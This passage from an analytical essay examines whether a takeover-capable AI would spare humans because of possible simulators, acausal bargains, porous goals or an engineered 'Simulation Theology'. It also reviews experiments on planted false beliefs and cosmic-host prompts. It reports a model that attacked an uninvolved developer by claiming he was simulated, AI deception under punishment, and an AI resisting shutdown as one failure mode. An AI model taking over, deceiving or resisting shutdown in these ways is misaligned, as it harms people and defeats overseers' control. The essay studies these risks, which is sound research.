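| Fanaticism | Can decide the act | Negligible beside larger promises |

Bounded utility works well here because the simulators' influence comes from the probability of punishment rather than an exaggerated size. Losing its whole future is about the worst thing that can happen to this agent, so a limit on utility leaves its reason to spare humans intact. The leverage penalty does not weaken this threat, because the simulators threaten only the agent. The penalty would weaken a simulator's promise to create 10³⁰ happy people as a reward for sparing humans.

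A fanatical agent with unbounded utility won't base its decision on its moderate credence in simulators. A hypothesis with a credence of 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ lives at stake outweighs the simulator hypothesis, and a less likely hypothesis with larger stakes outweighs that one. Whether the agent spares humans then depends on which of these remote hypotheses it considers. If it considers all of them, de Blanc's result applies and it may get no answer. Permissivism would allow the agent to ignore the remote hypotheses and spare humans because of the simulators, but would not require it to.

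The effect of a cutoff depends on where the agent puts it. The increase of 10⁻⁶ might be the difference between a probability of 10 × 10⁻⁶ that a simulator punishes it for killing humans and 9 × 10⁻⁶ that a simulator punishes it for sparing them. With a cutoff of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, the agent ignores only the second danger, and its reason to spare humans becomes ten times stronger. With a cutoff of 11 × 10⁻⁶, it ignores both dangers and kills them for the 10⁻¹⁰.

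## Bargaining with beings that may not exist

An agent can refuse the stranger who promises 10³⁰ lives and still consider a smaller offer from someone it has more reason to believe in. In 2024, David Matolcsi made a detailed offer of this kind to any AI that takes over the world, on behalf of humans who may never exist. He made it during the dispute with Soares that also produced the entropy objection.

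### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi assumes that some civilizations like ours will build a superintelligence that shares their values and later control a large part of the universe. He wants them to use a small fraction of it to simulate worlds where an AI is about to take over. Each simulated AI would be just capable enough to seize power and too young to tell whether its world is real. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, he would use real planets under an artificial sky and let life evolve there until it built an AI.

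The simulators then watch the AI. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leave humans unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators check the new code, reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms humans, or starts testing whether it is simulated before rewriting its code, gets at most a server to run on.

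Because the simulators pay outside the simulation, the offer can influence an AI that wants only real paperclips. Suppose such an AI values every planet equally and would lose one planet by sparing Earth. Let *s* be its credence that it is in one of these simulations, and assume that otherwise it is in base reality. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets with probability *s* and loses one with probability 1 − *s*. Sparing them pays when

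10*s* > 1 − *s*

which means when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If sparing Earth costs *c* planets, 10*s* has to exceed *c*(1 − *s*), and the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + 10). A larger payment lowers it.

| Planets lost by sparing Earth | Threshold if the payment is 10 planets | Threshold if the payment is 1,000 planets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
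| 990 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The AI may also give some credence to simulators who don't care what it does. It neither gains nor loses real planets in their simulations, so they don't affect its decision. It should accept the offer if its credence in simulators who reward it is more than *c*/10 times its credence in base reality. For example, suppose *c* is 1 and the AI assigns 0.5 to base reality, 0.44 to indifferent simulators and the remaining 0.06 to simulators who reward it. It should accept, because 0.06 is above the threshold of 0.05.

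Ten planets would not be enough if sparing humans slowed the AI down. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of everything reachable. If each galaxy has 100 billion planets, a one-year delay makes *c* 300 billion. Competition from aliens could increase the loss, but Matolcsi estimates that it would be at most one part in 100 million per year. He proposes that the simulators find out how much the AI expects to lose and promise it significantly more. If they promised one part in ten million of the universe, ten times the highest of these losses, the threshold would again be about 9 percent.

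### Why the AI has to commit early

As the AI expands and takes more computing power to simulate, its credence *s* that humans are simulating it should fall. Suppose *s* starts at 0.5. Sparing humans is then worth (10 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 4.5 planets on average. If *s* later falls to 0.01, sparing them is worth 0.1 − 0.99, a loss of about 0.9 planets, and an AI that was still free to choose would kill them. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to make a binding commitment to spare humans while it is still uncertain.

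He forbids early tests for the same reason. An AI that could check whether it was in a simulation without penalty would spare humans only in the simulation, collect ten planets there and lose nothing in base reality. No civilization would offer the planets on those terms, since doing so would save no real humans. An agent that can't tell what a stronger being wants usually benefits from waiting to learn more, but under this offer it would lose the planets if it tried to find out whether it was in a simulation.

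Some decision theories make the early commitment unnecessary. Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed*, an April Fools' Day essay on Slate Star Codex about superintelligence and God, describes a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now just loses you $5, but before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth almost $500,000 on average.

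An AI that learns it is in base reality is in the same position as someone who has seen heads. If it follows whatever policy would have been best before it learned this, it will still spare humans. Wei Dai, who proposed a decision theory of this kind, no longer fully endorses it and regards many of its problems as unsolved. An AI that does not reason this way would have to change its code before learning that it is in base reality to commit itself to sparing humans.

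That change may be hard to make. To guarantee that it and all its successors will protect humans, the AI has to solve for itself the problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs, and he points out that it should solve this problem anyway before it builds anything smarter than itself. But it must do so before becoming much smarter, and a young AI might not be able to.

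### Whether the survivors could pay

Soares's most serious objection is that there may be too few survivors to pay. On the many-worlds interpretation, humans succeed in some branches and an AI takes over in others. Let *W* be the total weight of the branches where they succeed and *L* the weight of the branches where they fail. An AI that counts real planets in every branch should accept the offer when

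*W* × total payment by each surviving civilization > *L* × *c*

The number of simulations doesn't appear in this condition. A thousand simulations that would each give this AI ten planets are worth the same to it as one that would give it 10,000. Matolcsi accepted this, but he would still run many simulations because a less consistent AI might be influenced more by a high chance of being in a simulation.

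*W* can be tiny even if humans seem to have a reasonable chance. As Soares points out, someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success need not think it succeeds in 20 percent of branches. The result may depend almost entirely on facts that are the same in every branch, such as how hard it is to align an AI. If success from here required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to all turn out well, the survivors' weight would be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. The table shows what each surviving civilization would have to give up, using Ord's figure for a year's delay.

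| *W* ÷ *L* | Payment if sparing Earth costs one planet | Payment if it costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 planets | About a billionth of everything they can reach |
| One in a billion | A billion planets | A fifth of everything they can reach |
| 3 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10²² planets | About 8 trillion times everything they can reach |

Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, a surviving civilization in the last row could give up all its stars and secure only a twenty-fifth of a star for the victims.

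Matolcsi replied that the branches need not have separated recently. The survivors only have to be similar enough to us to think of the same bargain, so their history could have diverged from ours 200 years ago, when far more outcomes were possible. Another participant argued that even recent quantum events must matter more than Soares supposed. Quantum chance affects who is born, and even if one researcher's life changes the odds of success by only one in ten billion, that is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 events could change a great deal over 50 years, but still thought they would probably be too few to save a population that was close to losing.

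Including branches that split off earlier brings in more survivors, but also more victims. People in a branch that split off last year would recognize the dead as themselves and their families, while those in a branch that split off two centuries ago would be helping strangers and would have many other doomed worlds to consider.

The same participant suggested that civilizations could insure one another. Before knowing whether it will succeed, each would adopt a policy of giving up resources on the others' behalf if it does. Suppose only one in 1,000 survives, each survivor contributes a millionth of its resources, and transaction costs and rival offers reduce the value of these contributions by another factor of 1,000. Each doomed civilization could still offer its AI about a trillionth of a universe, or more than a billion stars. That is plenty if sparing Earth means giving up one planet,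 but about 200 times too little if it means a year's delay.

Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who tries to buy cancer insurance with a large tumour in his throat. Civilizations with good prospects would prefer to insure others like themselves. If alignment is too hard for anyone at our level of competence, nearly everyone willing to insure us would fail too. The scheme therefore depends less on our chance of success than on how closely the failures of different civilizations are correlated, which nobody has data on.

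### Whether they would pay, and who else might

Soares also doubted that the survivors would know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would not know which kind had killed their counterparts elsewhere. Matolcsi replied that simulations avoid this problem, because simulators can see what each simulated AI wants and give it that, or let it use its ten planets as it likes. He also thought, with less confidence, that the survivors could trade without simulations by estimating how common each goal is among AIs that humans might build and devoting planets to each goal in proportion. After the two men began to negotiate a bet, Soares conceded that the AI should accept such offers as long as the simulations were convincing and the simulated AIs' values did not differ from its own in some predictable way.

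A harder case is an AI whose wishes the simulators would find abhorrent. Matolcsi would try to find a substitute that the AI considered equally good, but he accepts that there may be none, in which case the AI has no reason to cooperate.

The survivors might also have other uses for the planets. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two half its size, so the survivors would lose value by giving away any part of theirs. Matolcsi replied that many people would gladly give up a few unused planets to save an Earth full of people, and that a small minority could supply the planets for the whole scheme. This seems right about people today, but Dai pointed out that they can't bind their successors, just as a child who vows to spend a fortune on comic books can't bind the adult. Matolcsi thought the adult might well honour the vow if it took only one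 part in 100 million of the fortune. If the AI thinks the simulators have only a 0.5 probability of keeping their word, the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6, so moderate doubt about human promises makes the offer weaker but not worthless.

Another critic pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill the universe with simulations of its younger self, so that a young AI would expect to be in one of those rather than in a simulation run by humans. But if those simulations offer no reward, they don't affect the young AI's decision, just as indifferent simulators don't. To beat the humans' offer, the victorious AI would have to reward its younger selves with more than ten planets for refusing to give up one. An AI that values planets equally would not make that trade, whereas some humans would give ten planets for Earth.

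Other bidders might want humans dead. Matolcsi thinks an AI on Earth would first suspect the successors of some civilization like ours of simulating it, because they have the most obvious reason to. Those successors could be humans or AIs that had replaced them, and he argues that humans have at least as good a reason to run the simulations as the AIs do. This breaks the symmetry between protectors and enemies that the many-gods objection relies on, but only if humans succeed often enough to be among the likely simulators, which again depends on *W*.

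Of the possible buyers, Soares takes most seriously an alien civilization that the AI might actually meet. The AI could scan human brains, kill the humans, and later sell the copies to aliens who wanted them for kind or unkind reasons. This requires no simulation and no reasoning about other branches, and storing the data would take few resources. An AI that expected such a sale would have a reason to preserve information about humans but little reason to keep them alive on Earth.

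In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that powerful agents deal with each other only for "verifiable benefit". That fits this kind of sale well, because alien buyers can inspect what they are buying and would not care that the AI had betrayed its makers. The claim does not count against Matolcsi's offer, because the simulators check the AI's code before they reward it and so do not depend on its reputation.

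Humans who decide today whether to release an AI can't check its code in this way. Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* argues against the belief that agents who use logical decision theory will be friendly to one another. Such an agent treats its choice as determining what its reasoning outputs everywhere that reasoning is run or predicted. It cooperates if the other party's cooperation depends on its own. Humans who release an AI on a vague guess that it will share the universe with them would have released it whether or not it was going to share, so the AI gains nothing by sharing.

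### Offers and threats

An offer leaves its target at least as well off as if the other party had never got involved, while a threat leaves the target worse off unless it obeys. Matolcsi wanted his scheme to contain only offers, partly for moral reasons and partly because he thought a smart AI might refuse to give in to threats.

Refusing every threat can be a good policy even though each refusal may lead to losses. Suppose a blackmailer can demand 10 planets from an agent and destroy 100 if the agent refuses, but loses one planet by making the demand. If the blackmailer can predict the agent's policy, it will threaten an agent that gives in, and that agent will lose 10 planets. It won't threaten an agent that always refuses, because it would lose a planet and gain nothing.

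Refusing to give in will not deter some blackmailers, perhaps because they predict badly or like destroying things. Suppose *e* is the chance that someone threatens the agent despite its policy of refusing and then carries out the threat. The agent then loses 100*e* planets on average, so refusing is better than giving in if *e* is below 0.1. The agent should therefore refuse if it is surrounded by accurate predictors, but it might do better to give in if it faces fanatics who would carry out their threats anyway.

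The policy of refusal works only against beings who punish in order to change what the agent does. A simulator might end every simulation in which humans die, because nothing interesting happens afterwards. It isn't trying to influence the agent, so refusal has no effect on it. The same is true of a god who punishes murder because doing so is just, whether or not it deters anyone. The agent has to weigh these punishments as it would any natural danger.

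It is not always clear whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. Matolcsi has a separate scheme for an AI that wants only to survive. The simulators guarantee its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human values. They give it a 50 percent chance of survival if it merely spares humans, and at most a 25 percent chance if it harms them needlessly. Matolcsi counts this as an offer because even the uncooperative AI gains some chance of a life it would not otherwise have had.

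Soares compares the AI's situation with one in which nobody runs the simulations. Every AI of this kind would then be in base reality and in no danger from simulators. By running simulations, humans create copies that they may switch off, and the danger to those copies puts pressure on the real AI. An AI that cares about what happens to all its copies could regard this as a threat and ignore it, and if the simulators expected that response, they would have no reason to run the simulations. The objection is weaker when the AI is offered real planets and only wants paperclips. It loses no paperclips when someone creates a simulation and then switches it off, so it can only benefit from the offer.

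### Commitments that collide

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels, they crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has described "commitment races" between agents in this position. An agent that commits first can force others to adapt to it. When agents predict one another, an agent may not need to act earlier in time to commit first. If it resolves never to yield before thinking about the others, any agent that does think about it must treat that decision as fixed. Each agent then has a reason to commit quickly, when it knows least about the agents it will face.

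Intelligent agents can still end up fighting. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes the strategy that turns out best from the one that is best given what the agent knew when it chose. Two agents that fight could always have done better by agreeing to the fight's outcome without fighting, but each may have had good reason to risk it. Suppose two rivals are dividing 100 galaxies, and each thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other will accept 40. Demanding 60 then yields 54 galaxies on average, while settling for 40 yields only 40. If both therefore commit to demanding 60, they fight over all 100.

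A policy of refusing threats can cause such a fight. Two AIs might each regard any share below 60 percent as extortion, and both could sincerely believe they were only resisting blackmail.

Matolcsi's promise is itself an early commitment. One commenter warned him that bargaining across branches might have frightening consequences that nobody has worked out, and suggested that he promise only to think carefully about the scheme after humans have succeeded. Matolcsi feared that once he and his friends were safe, he would find an excuse not to carry out the scheme. He proposed to commit to it unless serious new drawbacks appeared. This exception makes the commitment more cautious, but it also gives the AI another reason to doubt that it will be honored.

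### Cooperation through correlated decisions

Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a form of cooperation that doesn't require simulations or a particular partner. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents that reason much like the superintelligence but want different things. When the superintelligence decides to help them, it learns something about what they are likely to decide, because they reach their decisions in a similar way.

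Suppose there are 1,000 such agents. Half want gardens and half want telescopes, and each cares about the whole universe. Each agent can make ten of the things it wants, or six gardens and six telescopes. If everyone is selfish, there will be 5,000 gardens and 5,000 telescopes. If everyone compromises, there will be 6,000 of each, which everyone prefers.

A gardener who compromises gives up four gardens. Suppose its choice raises the probability that each of the others also compromises by *k*. The 499 other gardeners would each make four fewer gardens and the 500 telescope builders would each make six more, so the expected change is

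−4 + *k*(500 × 6 − 499 × 4) = −4 + 1,004*k*

Compromise looks better when *k* is above about 0.004. With a million agents, the necessary correlation would be about a thousand times weaker.

The argument depends on treating a choice as evidence about what others choose. Many philosophers hold that an agent should consider only what its act causes. The gardener's act causes nothing elsewhere, so these philosophers would set *k* to zero and have the gardener make ten gardens. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* notes that agents who reason as Oesterheld recommends will not necessarily end up with more resources than others, so powerful beings may have no general tendency to reason this way.

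Even if superintelligences do cooperate, their compromise reflects what they want. It protects humans only if enough of them care about the species that create AIs. Sparing one planet takes so little of their resources that a few such agents might be enough, unless others care just as much about getting rid of those species.

### Goals that others can cheaply satisfy

Developers might not want to rely on an AI's natural interest in such bargains. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests giving the AI a goal that other superintelligences could easily use to influence it. For example, the AI might want at least one "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe. The AI can't put cookies in places it will never reach, but a superintelligence there could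 make one with very few resources, and the AI would do something for it in return.

Bostrom calls such a goal porous because it extends over a vast space and leaves nearly all of it free for other purposes. The aliens would gain influence over an AI on Earth, and any that cared about humans could use that influence to help them. The aliens would not need to know anything about the people living here, because the local AI would already know about them.

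For an AI whose main goal has positive value *U*₁, Bostrom's combined goal is, leaving out a negligible term,

utility = *U*₁ × (1 + 0.1 × *U*₂)

where *U*₂ is the fraction of independently created superintelligences that make a cookie. Suppose developers try to align an AI, fail, and produce one that wants to turn 10¹¹ galaxies into paperclips. Persuading 1 percent of the other superintelligences to make cookies would multiply its utility by 1.001, so it would give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸, in exchange. (Bostrom gives 10⁹, ten times what his formula implies.) If the aliens captured only 1 percent of that, only 1 percent of them cared about humans, and those devoted only 1 percent of their influence to the purpose, humans would still get 100 galaxies.

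The cookie has to be easy for developers to specify and for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for a civilization like ours to find, since it could offer little in return. A superintelligence could make a septillion different files in the hope that one was right. Bostrom explains why the human genome would not work for attracting aliens like us. In a small universe, nobody else would have that genome. In a very large one, almost any genome an alien might write down would be one that some AI wanted, so having ours would not single out our relatives.

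Rewarding the right behavior is also hard. If the AI counted every superintelligence that made a cookie, others could gain influence by copying themselves. Counting only those that arose independently removes that incentive but gives each one a reason to prevent others from arising. If too many superintelligences make cookies, each one's share of influence may be worth no more than the cookie, so Bostrom would have the AI care only about the nearest ones. And if others would make the same cookies anyway, the AI would get them without giving anything in return. He suggests counting only cookies that aliens make specifically to trade with this AI, but developers would then have to define what that means.

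These difficulties may be as hard to solve as the alignment problem the cookies are meant to help with. The scheme also has no effect on an AI that already exists without such a goal. Its main advantage is that it would change what an AI wants even if the AI gave no weight to simulators and had no other reason to bargain with distant beings.

### A pact among all superintelligences

Alexander imagines an AI from Earth that wants paperclips meeting one from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they can avoid the war by replacing themselves with a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This may be better than dividing the territory, because each material can go to whichever use suits it best.

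He then supposes that superintelligences in different universes can work out one another's existence and values. Each would join a pact to pursue the average of all members' values. Weak members might get as much weight as strong ones because any member could have been weak, and similar reasoning might lead someone to pay $5 in the counterfactual mugging. His Slate Star Codex post concludes, half in jest, that the result would be an all-powerful being whose nature is the moral law. It would care about mortals partly because some of its members had altruistic makers, and it might reward those who did its will by simulating them after they died.

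The inference from a deal between two AIs to a pact among all of them is weak. The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI can inspect the mixed AI before they hand over power, while pact members in different universes have to rely on predictions. Members also have to agree on how to compare a paperclip with a thumbtack or a human life, and each benefits from a scale that favours its own goal. A superintelligence that already knows it is strong would favour equal weights only if it reasons as it would have before it knew.

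The average might also not be moral in any ordinary sense. If most superintelligences have escaped their makers' control, their goals would dominate the average, and humans would depend on the minority of members who care about them, as in Oesterheld's and Bostrom's schemes.

### Defiance, conditional cooperation and deference

An agent that doubts whether more powerful beings exist could ignore them. It could instead cooperate conditionally, accepting offers that are worth more than what it gives up and refusing to give in to threats. Or it could defer to them in general, doing whatever it thinks they would want even if they have offered nothing.

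| | Defiance | Conditional cooperation | General deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such being exists | Loses nothing | Loses whatever it costs to spare Earth | Loses every resource it leaves unused out of respect |
| A being pays for sparing humans | Misses the payment | Gets the payment | Gets the payment if it guesses what the being wants |
| A being threatens agents that give in | Gives it no reason to threaten | Gives it no reason to threaten | Invites threats |
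| A being enforces its own rules regardless | Gets punished | Gets punished unless sparing humans is enough | Avoids punishment if it guesses the rules |

If no more powerful being exists, an agent that spares only Earth might lose 10⁻¹⁰ of what it could have had. Bostrom's good cosmic citizen would use only the share of resources that the cosmic host's norms allow, and an agent that doesn't know those norms might leave a tenth of everything unused to be safe. Suppose a being would take everything from an agent that spared humans but used the rest, and would not punish one that also left the tenth unused. The extra restraint is worthwhile only if the agent thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that such a being exists.

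Deference makes more sense for an agent with a satiable goal, because giving up the tenth would hardly affect how well it meets that goal. It would also suit an agent with moral motives, which might owe the host some respect whether or not the host could punish it. For an agent that wants only paperclips, conditional cooperation usually has the best balance of risks, provided that the agent has some credence in a being that would reward it for sparing humans and that sparing them takes few resources.

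Humans would be safer with an agent that bargains with possible simulators than with a defiant one, but their survival would depend on which simulators offer the largest expected reward. Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 0.1 to simulators who would give it ten planets for sparing humans and 0.05 to simulators who would give it 30 for killing them. The expected reward is one planet for sparing humans and one and a half for killing them, so the agent kills them. A deferential agent has the same weakness, and it would kill humans without any reward if it came to believe that the strongest being wanted them dead.

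## Giving AI systems this belief, and measuring its effects

An agent that defers to more powerful beings does what it believes they want, so developers might try to choose that belief for it. Josef Habdank proposes a way to do this in *A testable framework for AI alignment*. His Simulation Theology describes a particular simulator with a reason to want humans unharmed. He has not yet tested the doctrine on an AI. Other researchers have measured how language models respond to prompts about a cosmic host, to planted false facts, and to signs that someone is testing them.

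### The doctrine of Simulation Theology

Engineers often train robots in simulation. One control program learns from thousands of virtual robots as they practise walking, and the engineers then install it in a physical robot. In Simulation Theology, our universe is a training run of this kind. Each human life is one practice attempt, and an optimizer in base reality uses these lives to train a single network. Once the network is good enough, the optimizer will give it bodies and send it to work where nobody can supervise it.

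An AI that accepts this picture has three reasons to protect humans. First, the world exists for the sake of human lives, and the AI can share that purpose. Second, the optimizer would end a run that no longer produced useful data, and the AI would end with it. Third, the optimizer sees everything in the present state of the simulation, including what the AI does. Habdank thinks that each reason makes up for a weakness in the others. Observation alone restrains an AI only while it believes in the observer. A shared purpose alone is one more rule that the AI might set aside, and the threat of the run ending might, by itself, tempt the AI to gamble that a single offence will go unnoticed.

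Most of the doctrine's prohibitions depend on how the optimizer trains its network. On-policy training methods use only data from the actions of the program being trained. If the optimizer uses such a method, it gains little from an AI's own experience, and the AI cannot take humanity's place. If the AI coerced or manipulated people, they would be acting out its choices, which would corrupt the data, and people who all lived the same life would add almost nothing. The doctrine therefore forbids killing people, enslaving them, altering their brains or keeping them in endless entertainment.

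An AI would know, however, that engineers also use off-policy methods, which can learn from another agent's behavior. An optimizer with such a method might learn as much from AIs as from people. The argument about what the AI stands to lose has a similar gap. Habdank argues that the optimizer would not rescue the AI when the run ends, because that would take a separate, resource-intensive procedure that the run does not need. He concedes that a rescue would still be possible, though it would not serve the run, and an AI that thought itself worth rescuing would have less to lose.

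The doctrine also sets what Habdank calls an authority limit, under which neither the AI, its developers nor Habdank himself may claim the optimizer's approval for an act. The optimizer runs the simulation to find a network that does not exist yet, so even the optimizer doesn't know exactly what it is looking for, and nobody inside can know more than the general direction. A more intelligent AI could not work out the rest either. It is easier to know what ruins a training run, since any run fails if its data are missing, corrupted or all alike. Habdank is therefore confident about what the AI must not do and says little about what it should achieve. But this confidence depends on the premise that the optimizer is training humans, which is already a detailed claim about what it wants.

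### The failures Habdank expects

Habdank lists nine ways the doctrine could go wrong. In four of them, the AI draws a harmful conclusion from it:

- Suffering is useful training data, so there is no need to prevent it.
- The AI's work serves the run, so it should resist being shut down.
- Human lives need more variety, so the AI should arrange it.
- The AI knows what the run needs, so it should enforce the optimizer's wishes.

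He answers mostly with the authority limit. The AI can see that hardship hurts people, but it cannot know whether hardship helps the run, so it may not cause hardship or withhold help on those grounds. He adds a separate rule for shutdown, under which the AI must accept human decisions that are legitimate and those whose legitimacy it is unsure about. His version of the threshold condition supports this rule, because the AI's stake is the survival of the whole run, and switching off one AI does not end the run. An AI that believed humanity would die without its protection could still conclude that shutting it down would end the run.

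The other five failures concern the belief itself. Outsiders might manipulate the AI by claiming to speak for the optimizer. The AI might lose the belief or only pretend to hold it. Training on a theory about the purpose of the world might make it grandiose, or lead it to treat trivial matters as moral crises. Finally, the scheme might be dishonest.

The authority limit helps only if the AI applies it even when it would rather not. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that reasoned badly in this situation. During a hacking exercise, an Anthropic model attacked an uninvolved software developer and claimed that the developer was simulated. When the researchers questioned it and other models about the case, they found 15 kinds of invalid argument, such as pointing out that the date was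 2026. All of them supported the conclusion that the developer was not real, which allowed the models to carry on with the task. An AI trained in Simulation Theology could reason in the same way about whether somebody's suffering has training value.

### Whether the belief is honest, and whether it would last

Habdank accepts that engineering a belief can amount to a noble lie, and he sets four conditions to prevent that. The doctrine must not contradict any observed fact. Developers must present it to the AI as an unconfirmed hypothesis to hold with a credence that fits the evidence. The AI must tell users who ask that people constructed the doctrine, and the developers must publish it.

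An AI taught under these conditions would not be deceived, but it would have little reason to believe the doctrine. Habdank says openly that he made humanity the purpose of the simulation because this serves alignment, not because anything in robotics requires it. Developers would therefore teach the doctrine whether or not it was true, so learning it from them should not make the AI more confident in it.

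Whether the doctrine restrains the AI then depends on the AI's prior. Suppose killing humans would gain the AI 10⁻¹⁰ of the value of its future but, under the doctrine, would end the run with probability 0.9. The AI holds back if its credence in the doctrine is above about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under the universal prior, the credence is below that threshold for any doctrine that adds more than 33 bits to the description of the world, and this one would add far more. Other priors could easily give a higher credence.

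The many-gods objection applies here too. People on Earth use simulations to train AIs, so a simulated world might exist to train its AIs, with humans only as part of the environment. If the AI found this rival hypothesis equally credible and expected the simulators to reward a takeover, the two beliefs' effects on its behavior could cancel out. The rival also meets Habdank's standard for a worldview, which requires only that it be consistent with itself and with the evidence.

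Training might still instil a belief without giving the AI any reason for it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers train a model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and scripts that treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model's beliefs changed after training on such documents, even though it rated many of them as machine-written.

Beliefs from a prompt are shallower than trained ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put a false fact in a small model's prompt. The model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in only 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. After they trained it on documents covering 10,000 other false facts, each document preceded by its fact, the figure for new facts rose to 86 percent. But when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed,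 the model gave up these beliefs more often than beliefs that the researchers had trained in one fact at a time.

Habdank suggests synthetic documents as one way to teach his doctrine. The documents in these experiments work by presenting an invented claim as settled, which his honesty conditions forbid. Documents that described the doctrine as an open hypothesis would meet those conditions, but might teach the AI only that the hypothesis exists.

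A superintelligence could also trace the origins of its beliefs much better than an eight-billion-parameter model can. If it found that its developers had planted a belief without telling it, it would have reason to doubt whatever else they had taught it. Habdank acknowledges that a superintelligence might reject his doctrine for a simpler or better-supported one, and he recommends the doctrine only alongside monitoring and other controls.

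### The experiments Habdank proposes

Habdank wants to compare nine versions of the same model. One learns the full doctrine. Comparing it with the other eight would show which part of the doctrine, if any, causes an improvement.

| What the model learns | What follows if it behaves as well as a model with the full doctrine |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | The doctrine has no effect |
| General safety training | Any extra safety training would do |
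| An observer sees everything, without consequences | Belief in observation is enough |
| Bad conduct leads to shutdown or punishment | Deterrence is enough |
| Its survival depends on human welfare, with no simulation | The stake is enough |
| Human flourishing matters, stated plainly | The purpose is enough |
| An equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to conduct | Any elaborate story would do |
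| The doctrine's rules without its story | The rules are enough |

The main measurements would be how often each model acts covertly, whether it accepts shutdown, and how much its conduct changes when it thinks nobody is watching. A small change would support the doctrine only if the model also rarely misbehaved, because a model can misbehave consistently. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), for example, the language model Qwen played a game with punishments for deception. It deceived others in 21.4 percent of cases when punishment was transparent and 21.7 percent when it was anonymous.

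Habdank would also measure how much credence each model gives the doctrine, then raise or lower it by further training and see whether the model's conduct changes too. He would test whether the belief is robust by presenting the models with arguments they had not met in training. He predicts that the doctrine's advantage will grow with the size of the model, and says that the case for it weakens if the advantage shrinks. This is the most important prediction for a superintelligence, because a belief that works only on models too weak to examine it would be useless in one.

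The work would begin with system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation, and then move to fine-tuning, inspection of the models' internals and finally pre-training. None of these phases has produced a result. Habdank says that nobody has trained Simulation Theology into a model and that every claim about its effects is a hypothesis. The first phase would be cheap to run because it needs only existing models and a set of prompts. However, he warns that a model may ignore a prompt or just play along with it.

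### Prompts about a cosmic host

The closest match to that first phase is *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project that tested whether prompts could make language models give weight to Bostrom's cosmic host. It started from 37 principles modelled on Anthropic's early published rules for its Claude models. Language models playing six ethical delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and an advocate of the cosmic host, proposed amendments to each principle. The project then merged the results into a single "constitution" that expressed either 10 or 90 percent credence in a cosmic host.

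The models then read 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each, they chose between an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first and one that followed cosmic norms. Most models went through the scenarios three times under each condition.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18 percent of the time. That share rose by 17 percentage points under the 90 percent constitution and fell by 15 under the 10 percent constitution. The share for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 3 points under the 90 percent constitution. Each of the 30 scenarios accounts for 3.3 points, so Gemini changed its answer in about five scenarios and Claude in about one. Running the same scenarios three times reduces random variation but doesn't show how the models would respond to other scenarios.

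The fall under the 10 percent constitution may be Gemini's response to that document's many principles about human welfare. The fall would otherwise look odd, because the document gives a cosmic host some credence and the baseline mentions none. Comparing the two constitutions is somewhat fairer than comparing either with the baseline. Gemini's results under them differ by 32 points, although the constitutions may differ in more than the stated credence.

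A third document produced the most surprising result. It left out aliens, simulations and the cosmic host, and kept only an abstract account of how to choose policies that other reasoners might share. With this prompt, cosmic choices rose by 25 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 26 points for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the 90 percent constitution, the rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 12 points. This might mean that Gemini responds to the reasoning behind cosmic cooperation, not just to talk of aliens.

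A simpler explanation, though, is that the third document lacked the 90 percent constitution's rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. In one scenario, the cosmic answer was to keep an engine running although trillions of simulated agents suffered intensely. Several models chose that answer without a constitution and abandoned it under the 90 percent constitution, citing the rule. Removing the rule could therefore raise the number of cosmic choices even if the models ignored the decision theory. A document of the same length and structure with its reasoning scrambled would help separate the two explanations, but the project did not include one.

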